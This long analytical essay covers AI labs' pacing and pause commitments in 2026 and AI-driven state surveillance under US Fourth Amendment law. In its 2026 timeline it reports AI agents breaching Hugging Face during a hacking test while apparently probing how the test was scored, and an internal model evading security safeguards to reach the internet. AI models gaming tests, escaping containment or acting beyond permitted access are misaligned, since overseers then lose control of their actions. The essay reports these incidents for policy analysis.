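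Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies more careful. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It probably works better for practices that require little sacrifice and are easy to see, such as publishing a report on risks, than for giving up several months of progress.

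### How a voluntary safety framework works

Companies write safety frameworks that describe how cautious they intend to be. Amodei's company, Anthropic, wants every frontier developer to publish one, along with a "system card" on each model's abilities and risks and regular reports on the developer's overall risk. California and New York already require the frameworks and system cards, but developers still largely decide what their frameworks commit them to.

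Under a typical framework, a company tests its model for a particular danger, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company decides in advance what result would be worrying, and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses that threshold. These might include filters against misuse or better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release or stops training until they are. The weakness is that the same company picks the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

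Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to something similar. Anthropic still wanted governments to enforce openness about these plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act on their own. A government that used a well-behaved model to watch its citizens would not necessarily cross the thresholds for any of those dangers.

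In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. The race model predicts similar behavior when everyone knows who is ahead, because the leader is then only as careful as its lead allows.

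A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one is more likely to win, and everyone has to live with its level of caution. But the old pledge mattered most when Anthropic had no comfortable lead and competition made it tempting to skip precautions. Rivals also lost a reason to relax, since they can no longer count on Anthropic to stop.

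A company loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to arrange this. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another on when to pause. They could also share an auditor and all pause if any company's model fails its tests. Finally, the law could require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find any. In each case, they would resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

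### What happened in 2026

In June, before the year's best-known accident, Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies work out how to slow down together, because AI was improving so fast that people might lose control of it. The company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" (*Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

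In July, AI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

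The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed individual members for the group. Amodei heads a competing company, Anthropic, but he adds that milder incidents had happened there too, and that every developer should act as if the breach had been its own.

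Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in his newsletter, thezvi. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party, and did not want a pause.

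In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

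OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

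Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed.

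In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. A slowdown without that research would only postpone the problem.

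More companies joined the effort on September 29, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomes it as similar to his own proposal for evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that drops its auditor might be embarrassed but would not be penalized.

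### The announcements of November 30

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait at least 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the waiting period could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

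The company is also using the pause to reassign staff. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei says he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with the company's security by January.

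Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. Those documents described the delay as a business risk, but after the listing Anthropic presented it as evidence of responsibility. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that some date probably did move, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. The listing documents are therefore better evidence than the essay, though they cannot show whether the company used the extra weeks well.

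Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November. This is consistent with his promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, but it suggests that the harm to current business was modest. The company was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

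Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The company suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing among 10 equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

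OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results over time. This might help an eventual regulator, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate the figure differently. Publication could also add to the danger, because in the race model rivals who learn how far ahead or behind they are may take more risks. They would gain more from learning how cautious the others are, which perplexity scores do not measure.

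Amodei wants evaluators inside every company, and they could provide that information. Anthropic has begun working with some. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, companies are reluctant to grant the access that would let competitors trust their promises.

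### Did voluntary restraint work?

On the optimistic reading, companies slowed down without a law to make them. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but events in 2026 showed that this was too pessimistic. Anthropic says it held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thinks this gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic began holding the model back in the same month that it weakened its written pledge, so a company can act more cautiously than its policy requires. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own tests. When Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, much as one would expect in a race to the top.

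OpenAI's pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong, but Anthropic's November delay and its decision to hold back Mythos did not. The September escape is a stronger reason for pessimism, because it suggests that a company can pause in good faith and still resume too soon. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its defenses and had judged them good enough to restart its largest run, but it lost control of another model within a month.

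The escapes also happened inside the company, during testing and training. A framework that only covers public release cannot prevent such accidents. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. UA.News reports that Amodei now wants companies to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it.

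The pauses also did not restrain competitors. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is the worst position in the race model, that of a careful team whose rival has not noticed its caution. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown by one country would give China the lead. Roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so investors also have a lot to lose.

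In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that competition with China is a weaker reason to drop safeguards than its supporters believe. By his figures, the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead gains only a few months and still faces the danger. This is a good argument against giving up safety for speed, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to pause, because a company with a small lead could easily lose it by pausing.

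Companies could try to solve the problem by slowing down together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a slower race would help the laboratories financially, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Regulators would have to judge whether an agreement protects the public or mainly protects profits. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

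Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to make the waiting period legally binding, at first for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares the situation to driving toward a canyon in thick fog, and says that Amodei has barely touched the brake when he should stop the car.

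Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts to improve itself, it will need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, closer to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep improving models with older systems while they waited.

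## How AI changes what a state can learn about people

A slower AI race would give researchers more time to make AI systems do what their operators want, but it would not stop operators who want to spy on the public, which is what civil-liberties advocates worry about most.

Governments spied on people long before AI, but they needed a large staff to do it. Faiza Patel writes in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that during the Vietnam War, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents against civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Guariglia argues that many of people's protections used to depend on surveillance being expensive. Following one person took a lot of work, and nobody could reconstruct the past movements of someone who had only just come under suspicion. According to *From Democracies to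 Autocracies* (2026), AI's contribution to state surveillance is a dramatic fall in cost and labor.

To use data against someone, an agency has to collect records, link them to a person, infer what they reveal, decide whom to single out, and act. AI has lowered the cost of some of these steps more than others.

### Collecting and linking records

Even before language models existed, states could collect data about people without a large staff. Phones and apps record where people go, and agencies can buy the records from data brokers, often without a warrant. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. No staff could read that much, but AI makes it worth collecting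 because software can now search material that analysts would never have had time to open.

Linking the records to people used to be harder. Older software joined datasets through a shared field, such as a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into those fields. A forum post under a false name had no such field to match, so an investigator might spend hours working out who wrote it. Agencies had time to do this only for people they were already interested in.

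*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the names and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 correctly (67 percent), named 25 wrongly and declined to answer for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, an agency could try to identify 100,000 accounts, one for every person in the Army's files, for $100,000 to $400,000.

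People who advertise their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists correctly, based on the researchers' own checks of the matches.

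Matching people to accounts gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only gradually. In a separate experiment that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, the share of people found fell from 68 to 55 percent as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, with nine in ten guesses correct. Lermen and colleagues project 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, but that is far beyond their data. Everyone in the experiment also had an account to find. If most people had none, many more of the guesses would be wrong.

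The models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed. What changed was the price of noticing them.

### Inferring what people did not disclose

An analyst who read enough of someone's posts could often guess that person's politics, but no agency could assign an analyst to everyone. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether two language models from 2024 could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on other subjects. On the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The better model scored 0.80 for about 2,000 Reddit users and 0.69 for about 3,500 Debate.org users. Posts about religion and economics revealed more about a person's party than posts about sports or fashion.

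The Reddit result probably overstates the models' ability, since Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in partisan forums. But the models' confidence did track their accuracy to some extent. On individual texts, their least confident answers were little better than chance, while the better model's most confident ones scored above 0.8. An agency could ignore the low-confidence answers and still learn the politics of a great many people.

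Photographs give AI models more clues about a person. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to infer 12 attributes, such as income, religion and health, from more than 500 invented social media profiles. They report that the models were faster and more accurate than human investigators. This is weaker evidence about real people, because AI wrote the profiles and other AI models graded the answers.

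An agency can combine such inferences with the records it has bought. Guariglia gives the example of someone who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its posts and carries a phone that is near the building during services. Together, these facts come close to revealing the person's religion, even though none of them does so alone.

Patel points out that an analyst can also start with a characteristic and ask for everyone who has it, such as people likely to join a protest against immigration arrests or to organize an anti-abortion rally. Investigators used to need a suspect before starting work, but this kind of search can produce a list of suspects.

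### Flagging people and acting

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, has bought several tools for choosing whom to pursue. In April 2025 it gave the data-analysis company Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million for a system to help with "targeting and enforcement prioritization", according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. Palantir also built ICE an app, ELITE, for targeting immigrants. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that some new employees could use restricted information in the app before passing background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires.

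Some of these tools analyze what people say. ARI's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* describes software that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, bought to combine social media monitoring with visa records and produce automated threat assessments of foreigners. ICE has also been seeking contractors who can use machine learning to find negative posts about the agency and build profiles of the people who wrote them, including their addresses, Social Security numbers and possible relatives. Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* reports that ICE says it already uses 12 AI applications and wants software agents that can carry out multistep tasks. The procurement records do not show which investigative databases those applications can access.

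Contracts show what an agency wants from software, but the software may not deliver it. ICE's investigative branch spent more than $150 million on an analysis platform called RAVEn before starting to retire the platform's analytical tools. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that RAVEn crashed and produced too few useful leads, and that staff in six of the eleven offices examined had largely stopped using its tools.

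The same branch had taken in about 99 million voter records by late May 2026, partly to look for fraud, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. It reported more than 2,000 leads and 68 cases presented for prosecution during 2025. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they cover different periods and the released documents give no total for convictions. The documents do show that human labor still matters, since 24,273 of the 26,563 immigration-service records that ICE had selected for further screening were still waiting on June 1.

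Acting on a flag can take much less work than checking it. A computer record can send a traveler to extra screening wherever she crosses the border. In January 2026 an ICE agent used a Palantir case-management system to create records on eight people who had been observing immigration arrests in Maine. Border officers stopped one of them, Carlyn Williams, in March, and the government has admitted that the agent's entry led to the stop, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The government says the agent thought the eight might threaten officers. The Department of Homeland Security calls the observers' lawsuit baseless and denies that it runs a database aimed at protesters, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

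The Maine case is good evidence of how widely one record can spread, but it is weak evidence about AI because a person decided to enter Williams in the system. The software then shared that person's suspicion with officers who had not been there. In June, ICE ordered an upgrade from Palantir for about $45.8 million. The upgrade combines such records with automated analysis. Biometric Update found no public explanation of what happens to conclusions drawn from a record if someone later corrects or deletes that record.

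### Why most flags can be wrong

A system can be very accurate about each person and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Imagine that a country of 330 million people contains 1,000 terrorists. Its government runs a system that finds 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

real targets flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

innocent people flagged = 329,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000

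share of flags that are correct = 990 / (990 + 330,000) ≈ 0.3%

About 334 people come under suspicion for each real terrorist found, because the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is so low. Innocent people outnumber terrorists by about 330,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate puts many of them under suspicion.

If an investigator spent one working day on each flag, checking them all would take about 1,500 people a year, as many as the Army's whole program. That workload makes it tempting to check less. Patel describes automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer's answer is correct, and adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a real threat more than for pursuing a false one. She cites a study in which five language models overestimated by 20 to 60 percent the chance that their answers were right. Guariglia warns that officials short of time will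 simply approve what the system produces. The person flagged could be refused an immigration benefit or placed on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

Better technology would help. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only how often the system flags an innocent person:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real target |
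|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,300 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 330 | 75% |

Technical optimists can fairly argue that research would prevent most of the harm to innocent people here by making the systems accurate enough. But the studies of language models have found nothing close to the accuracy this would require.

### What investigators gain

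A much larger share of flags is correct when police already have some evidence. Suppose they have narrowed an investigation to 1,000 people, 10 of whom took part in a plot. The original system would correctly flag about 10 people and wrongly flag about one, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. This improvement comes from ordinary police work, which has raised the base rate from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 100.

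After a bombing, police may have dozens of seized phones and thousands of hours of video, and only a day or two before an accomplice attacks again. An AI agent that does in minutes what takes an investigator hours could save lives. Criminals and hostile governments are also using AI, and an agency that refused to use it would have trouble keeping up with them. Even Guariglia accepts that combining scattered personal data would be useful in many strategic situations.

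Even a search of the whole population might be worthwhile if the next step took few resources and did no harm. The first system cuts 330 million people to about 331,000. A second test of equal accuracy would cut that to about 1,300, three quarters of them real targets, if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Two systems that use the same purchased data would often make the same mistakes. What officials do between the tests also matters, because a second look at a file is easier to justify than a raid.

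Outsiders can hardly tell how often such searches prevent crimes, because the secrecy that Guariglia criticizes for hiding the government's mistakes also hides any successes. The case for using AI in a particular investigation is therefore much stronger than the public case for searching everyone.

### When the target is dissent

A more accurate system puts fewer innocent people under suspicion, but it also makes the people the government is looking for easier to find. Whether that is reassuring depends on who they are. If the government were looking for 1,000 organizers of peaceful protests instead of 1,000 terrorists, the crude system would list the organizers among 330,000 other names, too many for police to visit. The best system in the table would give the government about 1,300 names, including 990 of the organizers.

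Political opinions are also much more common than terrorism, so a system with the original error rates would be right about a larger share of the people it flags. If 1 percent of the population, or 3.3 million people, opposed the government, the system would flag about 3.27 million of them and 327,000 others, so about 91 percent of its flags would be correct. The models that Lee and colleagues tested are far less accurate, but a government that wants to frighten its critics may not care much about mistakes.

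The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. They found that unrest led local police to buy more facial recognition the following quarter. One contract in Heilongjiang Province was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

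Showing that the purchases worked was harder. Police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which affect the likelihood of unrest but are outside police control. When the weather made unrest more likely, unrest rose less in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. A typical increase in the amount of technology (one standard deviation) cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

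AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the police results are less likely to merely reflect richer or better-run local governments. The evidence is still weaker than an experiment would provide, because the AI purchases were not random, even though the weather was close to it. The main estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in some versions of the analysis and only at the 10 percent level in others. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data predate current language models, which can search what people write as well as recognize their faces.

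The purchases also benefited the industry. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced almost 49 percent more software products, including products for ordinary commercial customers. So political repression helped to pay for technical progress, and the progress gave the police better tools. Facial recognition is very different from alignment research, but the finding gives reason to doubt that progress in AI will weaken repression without legal safeguards.

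### Officials who can refuse and systems that may not

Repression also needs people to carry it out, and some of them may object. An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse it, work slowly or tell a journalist. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress restricted the program and later ended it.

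The more people an unlawful program needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose a program needs 100 officials and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 percent. If AI does most of the work and the program needs only five officials, that chance rises to 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and real officials influence one another. One refusal may encourage others, and fear may silence a whole office. But a leader who needs only five people can also choose the most loyal ones.

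Better alignment can make state misuse worse. A system that reads messages and ranks suspects removes the same human check as Amodei's obedient drone army, though less violently. If the system were unreliable, its operators could not trust its lists or let it work alone. Making it do what its operator intends fixes that problem for every operator, including one who is breaking the law.

This does not mean that society is safer with badly aligned AI. A faulty system does not refuse orders on principle. Its errors may harm anyone, and people could also lose control of it. Human conscience is not very dependable either, since the Army found 1,500 agents for its program. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is indirect evidence. It fits the idea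 that AI reduces the number of people a government needs on the street, but it does not show that the officers they did not hire would have disobeyed.

Developers could train a system to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious official would. It might improve on the official by keeping a complete record of every request for a judge or inspector to read. But someone outside the agency would need the right to see that record, and the agency would have to use a version that still refuses unlawful orders. The system would also need to identify which orders are unlawful. If the law allows an agency to buy a person's location history and search it for signs of dissent, a system that refuses only unlawful orders will help the agency do so.

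## What the law allows and forbids in AI surveillance

American surveillance law limits how the government obtains information more than how it uses that information. An agency that obtains records lawfully can use AI to learn things from them that judges and legislators never expected.

### How a legal limit works

An officer usually needs a warrant to search someone's property. To get one, the officer swears to facts that show probable cause, which means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A judge decides whether the facts are sufficient, and the warrant must describe what the officer may search. If the officer breaks the rules, the person searched can ask a court for a remedy, such as keeping the evidence out of a trial. Inspectors and legislators look for abuses that never reach a court.

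The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how much can go wrong even in an ordinary robbery investigation. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had apparently been talking on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the building, then two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

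The warrant barely limited whom the officers could look at more closely. They first asked for more data on all 19 users, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson writes that they shortened the list only because Google insisted. Chatrie could challenge the search because the prosecution used the results openly. But even a defendant who shows that his rights were violated may get no remedy. The trial judge agreed with Chatrie that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence anyway because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

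Secrecy weakens every one of these protections. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying for intelligence purposes, reviews applications without hearing from the target. Most people whose messages an intelligence agency reads never find out, so they can't challenge the surveillance in court. The public may not know the rules either. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the court issued a ruling on March 17, 2026, and that the government missed a September deadline to declassify it. According to two senators, the ruling deals with how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant.

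A secret warrant is better than none, because it leaves a sworn statement that can be checked. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, contained 17 significant errors and omissions, and the surveillance court approved them. Unlike those who conclude from this that warrants are useless, Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the warrants helped, because an inspector general could count the errors in claims that officials had sworn to in writing. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty. If an agent had typed Page's name into a database instead, the search would have left a log entry but no sworn statement to compare with the facts.

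### From Katz to Chatrie

Judges used to ask mainly whether the police had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about recorded phone calls, the Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment's protection to privacy. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

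The test can cover technology that never enters a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the police pointed a thermal imager at a house to measure its heat. The Supreme Court called this a search, even though the device revealed no intimate details, because it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. A similar argument could apply to an AI system that works out what happens inside a home from records collected outside it. But *Kyllo* was about taking the measurement, and it does not settle whether drawing a new conclusion from information the police already have is a search.

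People have much less protection for information they give to a business. The Supreme Court established this rule, called the third-party doctrine, in a 1976 case about bank records and a 1979 case about dialed phone numbers. It reasoned that the customers had shared the information voluntarily and had taken the risk that the company would pass it on. If courts applied the doctrine without exceptions today, most of a person's emails, photographs and location records would be unprotected, because companies store nearly all of them.

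The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had ordered a phone company to hand over a robbery suspect's location records without a warrant. The records located his phone about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The justices held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because the records were far more revealing than a list of phone numbers and because people do not really choose to share their location when they carry a phone.

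On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had also searched Chatrie's records. Google's Location History was much more precise than the data in *Carpenter*, recording a phone's position to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of this data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. The police could also choose which two hours to get, which meant selecting about 60 readings from the roughly 21,600 made each month.

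The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data by switching the feature on. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to switch something on. She also compared location records with the emails, photos and calendars that people keep on a company's servers, so her reasoning would probably help someone who wanted to keep the police from reading their conversations with a chatbot. In May, before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether users can reasonably expect those conversations to stay private. Investigators already seek chatbot users' data, and in September 2025 they got a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user who had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

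The ruling may not help Chatrie. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and the good-faith exception may allow the evidence even if it wasn't. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, objected that the majority had ruled on an obsolete procedure. Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, so an engineering decision had blocked this use of geofence warrants before the Supreme Court ruled. The ruling still matters, because Google could reverse its decision and many other companies store people's locations.

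Courts have not settled when AI turns a series of lawful observations into a search. They have generally let the police use license-plate cameras without a warrant, since anyone can see a license plate. But police can now ask an AI tool to find every white pickup truck with a ladder in the back, and a network of cameras can follow one driver for months. A federal judge quoted by the Congressional Research Service wrote that such surveillance could at some point become too intrusive, and asked, "But when?" In a Baltimore case, a federal appeals court ruled that police violated the Fourth Amendment by recording much of the city from aircraft for 12 hours a day, even though each person in the pictures was outdoors and in public view.

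### Location records from a broker

Suppose a woman's weather app records her location every few minutes. The app's maker sells the records to a data broker, and a federal agency buys a year of records for her whole city. Her records contain a device number instead of her name, but they show the phone at her address every night. The agency then uses an AI system to find the phones that were at a protest in March, identify their owners and rank the owners by how many other protests they attended.

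The agency bought the records. If it had ordered the app's maker to hand over records from just the afternoon of the protest, it would very probably have needed a warrant under *Chatrie*. Faiza Patel explains in Just Security that agencies read *Carpenter* as a limit on forcing companies to produce records, not on buying them.

| | The agency orders the company to hand over the records | The agency buys the records |
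|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A judge, except in an emergency | The agency's own officials |
| Whose movements it can see | Those covered by the warrant | Everyone in the dataset |
| What it has to show | Probable cause | A purpose that its internal rules allow |
| Whether the woman can object | She can challenge the warrant if prosecutors use the evidence against her | She may never find out, and the government would argue that there was no search |

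The agencies' position is open to challenge. Kagan's opinion sometimes describes the intrusion as police demanding the data, which fits the agencies' reading, but elsewhere as police acquiring or gaining access to it, which could cover a purchase. The data on the woman's movements is just as revealing if the government bought it. In the agencies' favor, *Chatrie* involved a company acting under a court order, whereas a broker that sells to any customer does so voluntarily.

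Justice Neil Gorsuch would decide such cases by asking who owns the data. He agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's records, but he reasoned that the records were Chatrie's property because he could edit or delete them and his agreement with Google called them his information. That approach might do little for the woman if the weather app's terms allow its maker to sell her data, but it could help her if the maker promised not to. Either way, someone would first have to learn about the purchase and sue.

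For now, the main limits on the agency are its own rules. A 2024 framework calls for intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" commercial data but does not specify that location records are sensitive. Each agency decides, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security added some safeguards but relied almost entirely on agencies to supervise themselves. The Trump administration rescinded it on June 5, 2026. Patel points out that the replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties but does not detail how agencies should ensure this.

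### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, gives the government another way to get Americans' private information without a warrant for each person. It allows intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and searching the results. The surveillance court can approve these procedures for up to a year, but it does not approve each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

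Messages that Americans send to a target also enter the database. The FBI can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address without asking a judge. The government argues that it needs no warrant to search messages it collected lawfully, much as agencies assume they may analyze location records they bought. Locke Step describes two court rulings that cast doubt on the government's argument. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated searching the database as separate from collecting the messages under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated a US resident's rights by searching for his messages, but she allowed the evidence.

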